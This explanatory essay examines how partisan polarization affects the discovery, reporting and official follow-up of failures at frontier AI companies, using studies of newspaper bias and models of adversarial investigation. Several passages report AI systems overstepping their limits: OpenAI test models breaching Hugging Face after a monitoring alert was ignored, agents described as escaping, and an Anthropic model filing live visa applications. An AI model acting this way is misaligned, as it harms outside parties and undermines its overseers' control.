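# Does political polarization strengthen or weaken public scrutiny of AI companies?

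## What counts as public scrutiny and what polarization means

Public scrutiny of a company means that people outside it find and report its failures, judge them publicly, and pursue them through official action. Political polarization is a widening gap in opinion or feeling between rival parties and their supporters. Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general AI models, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They now face scrutiny in a polarized United States, and people disagree about whether polarization strengthens or weakens that scrutiny.

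One argument is that partisan hostility helps scrutiny, because people who dislike the other party have a motive to expose wrongdoing by its members and friends that a neutral observer would leave alone. The history of Congress gives this some support. Kamarck (2016), in *Congressional Oversight*, quotes the scholars Thomas Mann and Norman Ornstein, who described aggressive Republican oversight of the executive branch while the Democrat Bill Clinton was president. Under his Republican successor, George W. Bush, oversight "largely disappeared". The motive lasted only while the target belonged to the other party, and Mann and Ornstein also saw in it a near-obsession with scandal. Since an AI company belongs to no party, partisans have this motive to investigate one only if they come to see it as their opponents' ally.

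The opposing answer is that people dismiss a charge once it carries a party label. Iyengar (2024), in *Fear and Loathing in American Politics*, notes that Donald Trump's poll numbers improved just after several criminal indictments, and takes this as a sign that political preferences can withstand strong evidence. A party leader with devoted followers is an extreme case, and few voters feel that kind of loyalty to a software firm. Still, voters follow party cues, the signals from a party's leaders or media about what people like them think, and these cues can be about a company or a subject such as AI safety.

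Polarization could strengthen public scrutiny of AI companies by giving people a motive to look for unknown failures, but weaken it once a failure is known, because people may respond to the party label attached to it.

### Four steps from failure to consequence

Scrutiny begins with finding failures. This step is stronger when outsiders learn of more genuine failures and do not have to wait for the company to disclose them. Many false accusations do not strengthen it, because they use up reporters' and officials' time. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, reported a security incident. On 21 July OpenAI said that its own pre-release models had caused it during a test of their hacking ability (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, 2026). The victim had found the failure, but outsiders had to wait for OpenAI to disclose much of the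 story. OpenAI's technical report in late August revealed that there had been a monitoring alert on 27 June, weeks before the breach became public, and that on-call staff had then decided the test could continue (Sabin, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, 2026).

News outlets then decide whether to run the story, how prominently and for how long. This power over what the public hears about is called agenda-setting. It differs from tone, which is how favourably a story describes its subject. An outlet can expose a serious fault in a company it usually praises, or criticise a company daily over minor faults and never mention a serious one. Reporting is strong when serious failures reach most of the public, including people who follow only outlets friendly to one party, and weak when editors choose which failures to cover for their political usefulness.

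Public belief counts as scrutiny if people's judgement of a company changes with the evidence, whichever party the accuser belongs to. A voter who accepts a false charge against a company they dislike fails this test as much as one who dismisses a true charge against a company they admire. Polls can mislead because hostility to a company looks much like scrutiny in them.

The last part of public scrutiny is official consequence, measured by follow-through, the chance that an exposed failure leads to an investigation, a rule or a penalty. A company has little reason to change if officials only make speeches about it. The response should also fit the failure. An official who punishes a political enemy for a small fault but spares a friendly company after a large one is using public power but doing little scrutiny.

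Polarization may push these steps in opposite directions. Suppose that outsiders find one serious failure in five, and that officials act on half of the failures found. One failure in ten then has a consequence. If party rivalry doubled discovery to two in five and halved official action to a quarter, the result would still be one in ten, although the public would know of twice as many failures. Real cases are less simple, since an official can act on something few voters have heard of, and a company may fix a fault out of embarrassment alone. Still, a long list of exposés or failed bills cannot settle the question by itself.

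### Issue polarization, affective polarization and sorting

Political scientists disagree about how polarized Americans are, partly because the word covers several different changes.

Issue polarization means that the parties' politicians or voters move further apart on a question. An example would be Democrats moving towards requiring a government licence for powerful AI models while Republicans moved towards having no federal AI rules. Issue polarization mainly affects the last step, because people who agree that a company was reckless can still deadlock over the remedy.

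Affective polarization is dislike and distrust of the other party and its supporters, regardless of the issue. *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States* (Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues, 2019) describes Democrats and Republicans who call each other hypocritical, selfish and closed-minded, and who are unwilling to socialize across party lines. For example, a voter who favours safety tests for AI might dismiss the news of a failed test because a senator from the other party announced it, even though the two don't disagree on the issue.

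Researchers usually measure such feelings with a "feeling thermometer", on which respondents give a rating from 0 to 100 degrees, with 50 meaning neither warm nor cold. *What About Affective Polarization?* (Fiorina, 2024) reproduces the survey item, which introduces the exercise as one about "political leaders and other people who are in the news". A cold score may therefore reflect feelings about politicians more than feelings about their voters. This flaw matters less for studying scrutiny, since the people who publicly accuse companies are often politicians.

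Sorting occurs when people with similar views gather in the same party, which can happen without anyone changing their opinions. Downey illustrates this in *Polarization and partisan sorting* with wrestlers and basketball players whose average height was the same one year. The next year, people chose their own sport and taller people tended to pick basketball, so a gap in average height opened between the teams even though nobody had grown. Similarly, a conservative Democrat who becomes a Republican without changing any views widens the gap between the parties.

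Sorting and dislike are connected, though researchers differ on how. Mason (2015) argues that the sorting of liberals and conservatives into separate parties has raised social hostility more than it has made people's positions extreme, so that the electorate "may agree on many things" and remain divided. If she is right, voters of both parties could want much the same from AI companies and still distrust each other's accusations. *The Rise of Affective Polarization*, a later preprint using data from 1952 to 2020, finds that sorting by attitudes (ideology, policy views and feelings about social groups) can explain 53 to 63 percent of the rise in affective polarization since 1980, while sorting by demographic traits explains at most 2.5 percent. Broad agreement on AI therefore looks less secure, because if the parties did sort on the subject, the sorting itself could add to the dislike, which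 could then affect how people judge the next accusation.

### Inspections and complaints

How much polarization can affect whether failures are found depends on how outsiders look for them. McCubbins and Schwartz named the two main methods in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984). In "police-patrol" oversight, officials inspect on a schedule, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. "Fire-alarm" oversight begins when somebody complains or something goes visibly wrong. They were writing about how Congress oversees federal agencies, and they thought relying on alarms could be a sensible way to save effort.

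Members of Congress have their own reasons to prefer alarms. Kamarck explains that routine checking takes time and wins few votes, while a scandal brings headlines. She cites a count of oversight hearings, excluding those of the appropriations committees, that fell from 782 in the first half of 1983 to 287 in the first half of 1997. In both years the party opposing the president controlled the House, so party rivalry alone did not keep Congress doing routine oversight.

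*Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes three ways a legislator can learn what an agency is doing, each with a weakness. She can monitor the agency directly, but this takes a lot of resources. She can rely on the agency's own report, but the people there, who know the most, may be reluctant to reveal what they know. She can also rely on a knowledgeable third party, which spares her the monitoring, but that party may have private reasons to mislead her.

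Their model makes the last problem precise. A legislator must choose between an existing policy and a proposal, each a point on a line from 0 to 1, and everyone prefers the outcome closer to their own ideal point. If the existing policy is at 0.6 and the legislator's ideal is 0.3, she gains from any proposal between 0 and 0.6, but she may not know where the proposal lies. She can believe an informant whose ideal is also 0.3, because he wants the same outcome. An informant at 0.9 gains exactly when she loses, so she learns nothing from his word alone. She can still learn from him if the penalty for lying is large enough, or if she can pay to check the facts herself.

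A partisan who accuses an AI company falls somewhere between those two informants. He wants partly to make the product safer and partly to damage the other side, and his listeners cannot easily tell how much of each. This makes internal logs, emails and sworn testimony valuable, because an official can test them without trusting whoever supplied them.

AI companies face few inspections. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) judge in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, corporate accounts or food supply chains. Most outside assessors work from public information and publicly available products. Developers that give assessors more access usually do so under private contracts, and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. The closest thing the industry has to a police patrol is government testing in Britain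 and the United States, where testers have examined some models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

The rest of the scrutiny consists of alarms and self-reports. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). But under a reporting duty, the company still describes its own failure, and only if that failure crosses a legal threshold. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not cross the state's threshold. OpenAI did notify the European Union, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. GovAI adds that the public learned of that year's incidents only through independent researchers, government evaluators,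 the AI firms and the companies that AI agents had breached.

A government can be unaware of what an AI model does on its own website. Between May and August 2026, an Anthropic model under test filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department site because the practice form it was meant to use had failed to load. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. A White House task force then said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, but the incident practices that federal agencies published days later were voluntary.

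That leaves employees, who see problems early but have weak protection when they speak up. Ordinary whistleblower law covers people who report a violation of the law. In 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind objected that many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). In October 2026, twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI about three safety researchers it had fired after finding disappearing messages in their chats with an outside researcher. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information; the researchers say they never passed confidential information to anyone outside. Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers also wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not monitoring its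 newest models properly (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Whichever side is right about the firings, colleagues who saw them have a reason to keep quiet.

Polarization can influence a system that relies on complaints in more ways than it can influence routine inspections, which follow a fixed schedule regardless of public anger. A complaint needs a person willing to make it and an official or editor willing to listen, and party feeling can influence both.

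### The American institutions that can act on a company

In Congress, the power to investigate lies mostly with committee chairs, who come from the majority party in their chamber. Chairs decide which hearings take place. Committees can also issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or testify. Many House chairs can do this alone, while Senate chairs more often need a committee vote or the consent of the senior minority member. Members of the minority can write letters but cannot order hearings. In August 2026, for example, 51 House Democrats sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about escaped AI agents and called for hearings (Stanciuc, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, used his position as chair of a subcommittee on disaster management to open an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach (International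 Business Times, *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing*, 2026).

New laws are harder to pass. A bill needs a majority in both chambers, and in the 100-seat Senate most bills also need 60 votes to end debate. Neither party has held 60 seats since early 2010, so a federal AI law normally needs votes from senators in both parties. The president can also veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Party sorting makes these votes harder to find. When each party had liberal and conservative wings, a sponsor could look for the missing votes in the other party. Morris Fiorina argues in Stanford News' *Party sorting to blame for political stalemate, says Stanford political scientist* that such compromise is now much less likely.

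Other officials can act under existing laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It can demand documents and testimony, and sue. If a company advertises a safeguard that it does not use, the FTC can treat the advertisement as deceptive even without an AI statute. It usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of the general ban, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company later violates that order. The president nominates the commissioners and the Senate confirms them.

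Each state also has an attorney general, its chief legal officer, who can investigate and sue companies under state law. Voters elect this officer in 43 states, usually on a party ticket. Attorneys general don't need permission from Congress or the White House, and they can act quickly. Sabin reported that within about five weeks of OpenAI's admission over Hugging Face, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company and others had asked it to preserve internal documents. Congress can take away some of this power through preemption, which is when a federal law stops states from making or enforcing their own rules.

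## How partisan news outlets choose which failures to report

News outlets can strengthen scrutiny by uncovering a failure themselves or by reporting one that somebody else has already exposed. Uncovering a failure takes a source, time and usually money, and a reporter may spend months on it and find nothing. An editor need only decide to run a story about a known failure, as any newsroom could once OpenAI had admitted in July 2026 that its models caused the Hugging Face breach.

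The argument that partisan hostility helps scrutiny is mainly that partisan watchdogs uncover wrongdoing. These are the outlets, politicians and officials who look for wrongdoing mainly on the other political side. Most of the research instead measures how much space outlets give to known scandals, because researchers cannot count the scandals that nobody found.

### Political scandals in American newspapers, 1997 to 2007

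Puglisi and Snyder (2010), in *Newspaper Coverage of Political Scandals*, compared how about 200 American newspapers covered 32 scandals between 1997 and 2007. They studied how newspapers choose stories because readers can hardly detect that choice. Someone who sees no news about a politician cannot tell whether nothing happened or an editor left the story out.

A list of scandals taken from newspapers would have left out any that the press ignored, so Puglisi and Snyder looked for official investigations, mostly by the FBI and the Justice Department, and for cases in which a congressional ethics committee had imposed a severe punishment. They concede that some of these official sources may themselves have relied on newspapers. Their list has 13 Democratic scandals and 19 Republican ones. They set out to study financial scandals, although a few entries, such as Republican congressman Mark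 Foley's inappropriate emails to congressional pages, don't fit that description well.

For each scandal, they searched newspaper archives for articles that contained the politician's name and a word such as "guilty", "prison" or "scandal". They counted articles from the month before officials announced an investigation until the affair ended in a verdict, a resignation or a lost election, or until mid-2007 if it was still going on. Because some papers print far more than others, they divided each count by the paper's total number of articles over the same period, which they estimated by searching for the word "and".

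The researchers judged a newspaper's political leaning by its election endorsements from 1992 to 2006. They counted endorsing a Democrat as 1, endorsing a Republican as −1 and explicitly declining to endorse as 0. They then adjusted for candidates' incumbency and experience, so that a newspaper that backs whoever holds office would not look partisan. On the resulting scale, the *Chicago Tribune* is at −0.25, the *Denver Post* at 0.14 and the *New York Times* at 0.49. The standard deviation, which measures how far newspapers typically lie from the average, is 0.38, so each of these newspapers is about one standard deviation from the next.

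Leaving out some adjustments for local scandals, their main equation is:

coverage = scandal effect + paper effect + γ × (leaning × party)

"Party" is 1 for a Republican scandal and −1 for a Democratic one. The scandal effect accounts for some scandals being bigger than others, and the paper effect accounts for some papers covering scandals more in general. With those accounted for, γ measures the link between a paper's leaning and which party's scandals it covers more. Puglisi and Snyder estimated γ at 0.009, with coverage measured as a percentage of all the paper's articles. Moving from a Democratic to a Republican scandal changes "party" by 2, so one standard deviation of Democratic leaning (0.378) widens the gap in coverage by 2 × 0.009 × 0.378, or about 0.0068 percent of the paper's articles. The average scandal received 0.0262 percent. Dividing the gap by this average gives the study's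 headline result that a paper one standard deviation more Democratic in its endorsements gave 26 percent more coverage to Republican scandals than to Democratic ones. Republican-leaning papers did the opposite.

The bias was small in absolute terms because scandals were a tiny share of the news. Over 100 days, a paper that printed 100 articles a day would run two or three about an average scandal, and the bias would amount to less than one article. The bias appeared in news articles as well as editorials, with an effect of around 26 percent for news articles and 23 percent for editorials.

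To test whether papers simply give readers what they want, Puglisi and Snyder measured the politics of each paper's readers from election results in the counties where it sold. Readers' politics and the paper's endorsements had a correlation of only 0.3, so the researchers could examine the two separately. Readers' leanings were linked to coverage only when the scandal involved a politician from the paper's own state or district, and then only in the news pages. The paper's own leaning was linked to coverage wherever the politician came from. Puglisi and Snyder suggest that papers pander to readers only with news the readers already know something about, while editors with a partisan aim use any news that serves that aim.

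If the same holds for companies, owners' and editors' politics would affect coverage of a distant AI company more than readers' politics would. But the data end in 2007, before many papers came to depend on online subscribers. The study also compares different papers and does not follow any paper through a change of politics, so it cannot show that a paper's politics caused its coverage.

Puglisi and Snyder also found that papers with larger circulations, and papers in areas where the vote swung more between elections, gave more space to scandals of both parties. Papers with politically mixed readers may have more reason to cover both sides' misconduct, although larger papers also have more reporters, which could explain their extra coverage. Puglisi and Snyder suspect that bias is worse for obscure scandals than for the prominent ones they studied, because an editor can more easily ignore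 a minor official in another state. Many AI failures are similarly obscure. When a model misbehaves in a safety test, no famous person is involved, and few readers would notice if their paper didn't report it.

These findings concern how much space newspapers gave to known scandals. The sample includes only cases that officials investigated, so it omits any scandal that a hostile paper uncovered and officials then ignored. The study counts articles from the month before the announcement onward, which may include a few that prompted an investigation, but it does not separate these from the rest.

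### Who broke the story in 1872 and 1922

Two older scandals show more clearly where stories came from. In *The Rise of the Fourth Estate*, Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin (2006) collected every article that 19 daily newspapers printed during the main phases of each scandal. Only 17 of the papers existed at the time of each one. The scandals were fifty years apart, and the American press changed a great deal in between. In 1870, 89 percent of political dailies in large cities openly belonged to a party. By 1920, 62 percent called themselves independent, including some that used the labels "independent-Republican" or "independent-Democratic".

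Crédit Mobilier was the construction company of the Union Pacific Railroad, which had received large federal grants and loans. Oakes Ames, a Republican congressman with a stake in it, sold shares to other politicians at a price roughly equal to one year's dividends. On 4 September 1872, during President Ulysses Grant's re-election campaign, the *New York Sun* published a letter in which Ames listed the recipients. All but one were Republicans who supported Grant.

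Eight of the papers in the study also supported Grant. Four of them alluded to the letter but had still not reported it by the end of the month, and the other four reported it about two weeks late. The *Albany Evening Journal* called the story "the latest but not probably the last lie" of the campaign. On average, pro-Grant papers used "lie" or a synonym 1.6 times in the first two paragraphs of an article, compared with 0.3 times in Democratic and anti-Grant papers.

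The independent papers gave the story the most space, about nine times as much as the pro-Grant papers and more than twice as much as the papers that opposed him. Only four papers were independent, and one was the *Sun*, which had broken the story and had reason to promote it. Still, the pattern held the following February, when committees of Congress reported on the affair. By then the pro-Grant papers printed as many of the facts as the other papers did, but in less space. Partisan silence had delayed the news for some readers by weeks or months, until the official findings largely ended that silence.

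The Teapot Dome affair began in April 1922, when the *Wall Street News* reported that the government had leased a naval oil reserve in Wyoming to the oilman Harry Sinclair. The interior secretary had approved the lease, although the reserve came under the navy. By this time newspapers had dropped the insults that filled their news stories in 1872, but some partisan papers still left out damaging stories. Republican papers in Albany, Philadelphia and Waterbury printed nothing about the leases for more than two weeks, and three other Republican papers printed only one of the eight facts that Gentzkow and colleagues looked for. All but one of the non-Republican papers printed more than half. The researchers call this suppression because the news was by then available to every paper. It kept the news from fewer people than in 1872, because independent papers now had 73 percent of big-city circulation.

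Both scandals damaged Republicans, so the researchers could only guess that Democratic papers would have behaved the same way. The press may also have changed more slowly than the comparison suggests. Hirano and Snyder (2021) find in *Measuring the Partisan Behavior of U.S. Newspapers, 1880 to 1980* that newspapers became less partisan gradually, with as much of the change after the 1910s as before.

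Neither story began with a newspaper of the opposing party. The *Sun* was formally independent but not neutral. Its headlines included "The King of Frauds" and accused congressmen of robbing the people. Its source for the letter was not its own investigation but Henry McComb, to whom Ames had written it and who had been fighting Ames in court over railway shares. Like the self-interested informants in Lupia and McCubbins's model, McComb had a private motive, but he supplied a document that Congress could investigate. The *Wall Street News* was a financial paper with no party affiliation, and its report described the lease without alleging a crime. The evidence of corruption appeared only in January 1924, when Sinclair and another oilman disclosed that they had lent money to the interior secretary. Political hostility probably helped the *Sun* decide to publish, but two cases cannot show how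 often such hostility leads to a discovery.

### What local competition did to bias

A much larger sample has since supported the guess about Democratic papers. In *Newspaper Market Structure and Behavior*, Fonseca Galvis, Snyder and Song (2016) studied coverage of 121 scandals in 159 American newspapers from 1870 to 1910. They found that partisan papers gave more coverage to the other party's scandals and less to their own party's.

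They also found less bias where papers had local competitors, estimating that a newspaper with two competitors showed half as much bias as one with a monopoly. If a monopoly paper printed 30 articles about a scandal in the opposing party and 10 about an equally serious one in its own, the gap of 20 would shrink to about 10 with two competitors. One plausible reason is that a paper cannot hide a scandal that its readers can find in a rival paper, and looks dishonest if it tries. Economists' formal models give conflicting predictions about whether competition should reduce bias in this way or increase it.

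The modern evidence is weaker. Puglisi and Snyder also found that newspapers facing more competition showed less bias linked to their own leaning, but the result was rarely statistically significant. They point out that most newspaper markets had little competition in the years they studied, which leaves few differences to measure. It is also uncertain how far the older result applies to online news. An outlet today has hundreds of competitors, but their reports can embarrass it only if its own readers see them.

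Like the modern study, this one measures how intensely papers covered known scandals. It shows that competition made that coverage more even, but not whether competing papers uncovered more scandals.

### Corporate misconduct

Companies do not run for office, so an outlet has less to gain from damaging them, but outlets still cover corporate misconduct unevenly. *When Does Corporate Social Irresponsibility Become News?* (Stäbler and Fischer, 2020) examined 1,054 cases of misconduct, such as environmental offences, corruption and poor treatment of workers, and checked which appeared in 77 leading outlets in the United States, Mexico, Germany, Britain and France. Liberal outlets reported misconduct more often than conservative ones.

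Politics was only one influence on coverage. *Press Release from the Journal of Marketing* (Weingarden, 2020) reports that outlets were 39 percent more likely to report misconduct by well-known brands and 80 percent more likely to report it when the company was foreign. Outlets with a close advertising relationship with the company were 45 percent less likely to report it. In interviews for the study, editors at leading German outlets said they believed that neither advertising nor their paper's politics affected their choices. Editors cannot easily correct a bias they do not know they have, and an observer who looks only for partisanship could mistake an advertiser's influence for political bias.

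Coverage can also hurt a company even when no official acts. When at least four American outlets reported a case of misconduct, the company lost an average of $321 million in stock market value. Some of that loss must reflect how serious the misconduct was, since worse cases attract more reporters.

Conservative outlets may report less misconduct because they define misconduct differently. *The Ideological Imperative*, a study of how news organizations cover corporate social responsibility, argues that conservatives think such programmes favour progressive ideals and undermine shareholders' interests. An editor with that view might consider a broken environmental pledge minor, whichever party the company supported. The difference in coverage between liberal and conservative outlets would then depend on the kind of failure. For example, a conservative editor could ignore a chatbot that gives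 racially biased answers but report on one that refuses to criticise a Democrat.

All 1,054 cases were already known, so the study measures which outlets reported them. It cannot show whether liberal outlets also uncovered more of them.

### Praise for politically friendly companies

Two further studies test whether outlets favour companies, or company actions, that match their politics. In *Political Polarization in Financial News*, Goldman, Gupta and Israelsen (2022) compared the *Wall Street Journal*, which has a conservative editorial page, with the liberal *New York Times*. They collected print articles from 1990 to 2016 about the 100 largest listed American companies. They measured each company's politics by how its employees and its political action committee divided their campaign donations between the parties.

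In July 2004, for example, the manufacturer 3M, whose donations went mostly to Republicans, announced its results. The *Journal*'s headline was "Quarterly Net for 3M Rose 25% on Units' Strength", while the *Times* wrote "3M Shares Fall in Disappointing Earnings Outlook". Both headlines could be accurate and still give readers different impressions.

The researchers compared companies that gave only to Republicans with companies that gave only to Democrats. An article about a Republican donor was 9 percent more likely to be in the *Journal* than in the *Times*. The *Journal* also published 37 percent more good news about these companies, meaning articles that mentioned a rise in the share price, and its tone was 27 percent more positive. The researchers measured tone by counting positive and negative words from a standard financial dictionary.

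Several checks support a political explanation. The researchers compared the two papers' treatment of the same company in the same quarter, so differences in company performance can't explain the results. The *Journal* still used more positive words about Republican donors when both papers wrote about a company on the same day, and even in stories about quarterly results. The researchers also followed journalists who had worked for both papers, and found that the same person wrote more warmly about Republican donors at the *Journal*. Before 2007, the *Journal*'s own tone hardly varied with a company's politics. It began to vary after News Corporation, Rupert Murdoch's media group, bought the paper's parent company at the end of that year.

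The finding about which companies each newspaper covered is less secure. Manela (2022), in discussant's slides that share the study's title, points out that the test includes only articles the newspapers published, so it shows which newspaper an existing article is likely to be in, not whether a newsworthy event got any coverage. He suggests starting from days with known news, such as earnings announcements, and checking which newspaper reported it. He also warns that companies may donate strategically to whichever party can help them, so a donation does not necessarily mean that a company supports that party.

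*Fit to Print?*, a study in *Organization Science*, offers a better test of selection because it starts from the events. It covers 59 occasions between 2015 and 2019 when large American companies took a side in a political controversy, as PayPal did over North Carolina's law on transgender people's use of public bathrooms. The researchers recorded whether each of 57 outlets mentioned the company's action within three days, and in what tone. Outlets were more likely to cover actions that matched their politics, but did not describe them more favourably. Each one-unit increase in political match, on a scale based on standard deviations, raised the chance of coverage by only about 1.7 percentage points. When the researchers reran the analysis with thousands of combinations of other measures and controls, the result was statistically significant in just over half of them and never reversed direction.

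The studies measure tone in different situations, which may explain why they seem to disagree. Goldman and colleagues looked at everyday business news and whether the company was a political ally. *Fit to Print?* looked at openly political actions and whether the outlet would agree with them. It argues that outlets want to please readers who share their politics while staying credible to advertisers. They can do both by choosing congenial stories and reporting them in a neutral tone. Readers are alert to slanted wording in an article about a political controversy, but they may not notice a few favorable words in a report on quarterly profits.

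The two studies still partly conflict. *Fit to Print?* also examined coverage of companies' annual earnings calls, and found that an outlet's politics had no clear effect on whether it covered a call or on the tone of its coverage. Goldman and colleagues did find a difference between the *Journal* and the *Times* in earnings stories. They had 27 years of articles from those two papers, whereas *Fit to Print?* had five years from 57 outlets and scored tone with different software, so it could have missed a small effect. The difference between the two papers is probably real, but it is not good evidence of how American outlets in general behave.

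In both studies, outlets showed bias largely by giving attention and praise to companies that shared their politics, which is the more important result for scrutiny. Goldman and colleagues state, without giving the figures, that negative coverage did not differ with a company's politics. Neither study shows an outlet pursuing misconduct by companies on the other side, as newspapers did with politicians, but neither was designed to find it. The studies looked at coverage of earnings and political stands, which companies announce themselves, so reporters had nothing to uncover.

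### Accurate reports from a distrusted outlet

An outlet's choices can do harm when people who miss a story there don't find it elsewhere, or find it but don't take it seriously. Goldman and colleagues have some evidence that this often happens. Using brokerage records from 1991 to 1996, they found that investors traded more in a company's shares when the best-selling paper in their area wrote about it, but not when the other paper did. The researchers inferred what investors read from where they lived, and online news has since made other papers much easier to reach.

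Even when a report reaches people, they may discount it because of who owns the outlet. This is hard to study because a distrusted outlet may really be biased. In *Political Affiliation and Media Distrust*, Luo, Manconi and Massa (2026) found a case in which they could separate distrust of an owner from actual bias. When News Corporation bought the *Wall Street Journal*'s parent company, it also acquired Dow Jones Newswires, a service that sends brief factual reports to financial professionals. The researchers found no sign of a new slant when they compared the newswire's reports before and after the purchase for tone, the number of articles about each party's corporate donors, and similarity to the wording of other agencies.

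Investors nevertheless reacted less to the coverage after the purchase. Before it, the share prices of companies that made political donations did 1.14 percentage points better around the most favourable tenth of reports than around the least favourable tenth. Afterwards, the difference was 0.56 points. The reaction weakened mainly for good news about Republican-leaning companies and bad news about Democratic-leaning ones, the reports people would doubt if they suspected a Republican bias.

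The 2008 financial crisis, which came soon after the purchase, does not appear to explain the weaker reaction to the newswire. Share prices reacted as strongly as before to reports from Reuters and the Associated Press and to companies' own press releases. The reaction to the newswire also did not weaken for companies without political ties. Among institutional investors, those who leaned Democratic and those with poorer past results became less likely to trade in the direction the newswire's reports implied.

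Investors lost money by ignoring accurate news. Luo and colleagues calculated the returns from buying Republican-leaning companies after favourable reports and betting against Democratic-leaning ones after unfavourable reports. After adjustment for risk, this strategy earned about 5 percent a year following the *Journal*'s purchase, and the profits disappeared only after 2010. The *Journal*'s own tone did become more favourable to Republican-leaning companies, however, so readers who discounted its articles may have been right to.

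The study measures belief in published reports, not how much coverage outlets give known failures or whether they uncover new ones. But it suggests that uncovering a failure may achieve less when the outlet is identified with a party. If a conservative outlet accurately reported that a Democratic-leaning AI company had hidden a failed safety test, the people most inclined to doubt the report would be the company's political allies, whose criticism the company might find hardest to ignore. The investors who doubted Dow Jones were professionals with money at stake, and company results gave them regular chances to discover their mistake, but they still took about three years to do so. Voters who wrongly dismiss a report about an AI company lose nothing directly and may never see evidence that the report was right.

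## Whether rival partisan investigators find more than neutral ones

Economists have studied discovery with mathematical models because undiscovered failures can't be counted. They assume what investigators want and can do, then work out how those investigators would behave. Such a model can show what would have to be true for partisan watchdogs to find more failures at AI companies than neutral ones, but not whether they actually do.

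### Two opponents or one neutral investigator

Courts rely on both a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, though neither has the job of finding the truth. One economic reason, given in *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999), is that two opponents may gather evidence more cheaply than one neutral investigator. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates the model in a form easy to apply to an AI company.

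Suppose an official can tighten the rules on the company, loosen them or leave them alone. There may be evidence for tightening, such as a concealed accident, and separately there may be evidence for loosening, such as proof that a required test is useless. Each exists with probability α. Looking for one of them takes an investigator effort K and succeeds with probability q if the evidence exists, so a search succeeds with probability x = αq. The official changes the rules if she receives evidence on one side only, and leaves them alone if she receives both or neither. No court could verify effort or evidence, so she cannot write a contract that pays for either and has to pay according to her decision.

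Say she hires one neutral investigator to look for both kinds of evidence, and pays him w whenever the rules change. If he finds both, they cancel out and he earns no more than if he had found nothing. Looking for both changes the rules with probability 2x(1 − x), while looking for only one changes them with probability x. The second search is therefore worth his effort only if

w × x(1 − 2x) ≥ K

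If x is a half or more, no reward is large enough to make the second search worthwhile for him, because that search is at least as likely to cost him his pay as to earn it.

The official can avoid the problem by hiring two opponents and paying one only if the rules tighten and the other only if they loosen. Each is paid when his own search succeeds and his opponent's fails. If a search costs K in effort and succeeds with probability x, this happens with probability x(1 − x), so each will work for a reward of K / [x(1 − x)]. For illustration, suppose K = 1 and x = 0.3. Each opponent then needs a reward of about 4.8, and the official pays the two of them 2 in total on average, which equals the cost of their effort. The neutral investigator needs a reward of about 8.3 and is paid 3.5 on average for the same two searches.

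This neutrality is narrow because the investigator has no stake in the matter but his pay still depends on the outcome. A salaried tester at a government institute and a reporter whose editor can judge the evidence for herself are in different positions. Kim's *Partisan Advocates* (2014) extended the theory to contracts that reward the information itself, and still found that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents, especially when they argue opposite sides. That fits political journalism quite well, since people who badly want an outcome will often work towards it for little money.

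Beniers and colleagues also assume that investigators can neither forge nor hide evidence, but partisans plainly can hide it. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2009) studied an adviser who wants the same result as the decision maker but starts with a different opinion about the facts. The more their opinions differ, the harder the adviser searches for evidence, partly to persuade the decision maker, and the less he reveals of what he finds. A hostile investigator could therefore know more about an AI company than a neutral investigator would, but tell the public less.

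The model fits AI companies badly in other ways. An official who hires people to argue opposite sides can make sure that both sides are covered, but nobody assigns sides to political parties. If a company has friends in both parties, there may be nobody looking for its failures. It will still have a defence even if it has friends in neither, because it can pay its own lawyers and press officers.

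The evidence is also mostly inside the company, which makes q small no matter how much an outsider wants to find it. If x falls from 0.3 to 0.01, the reward each opponent needs rises from 4.8 to about 101. Few partisans want to embarrass a software company that much. A leaked document or a subpoena raises q directly, so it would help discovery more than a large increase in hostility would.

Beniers and colleagues show that timing also matters. Once one side has found something, the other can at best restore the status quo, so it will stop looking if the official rewards only outright victory. They propose having the two sides search in turn, with the second side's reward set after the first side's findings are known. In politics, nobody adjusts the rewards this way. After a hostile outlet publishes a damaging document, the company's lawyers will still search for evidence that could keep the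 rules unchanged, but a friendly outlet may see little benefit to itself and drop the subject.

### Slanted outlets and the reader who compares them

Even if rivals find the facts, they may print only some of them. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, asked what readers then learn. In their model, newspapers receive data d and report n = d + s, where s is the slant. A reader with belief b dislikes slant, because it takes effort to see through, but also dislikes news that contradicts him. His loss is

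χs² + φ(n − b)²

where χ and φ are the weights he gives to the two annoyances. If the weights are equal, a paper that wants to please readers with a certain belief does best to report a point halfway between that belief and the data.

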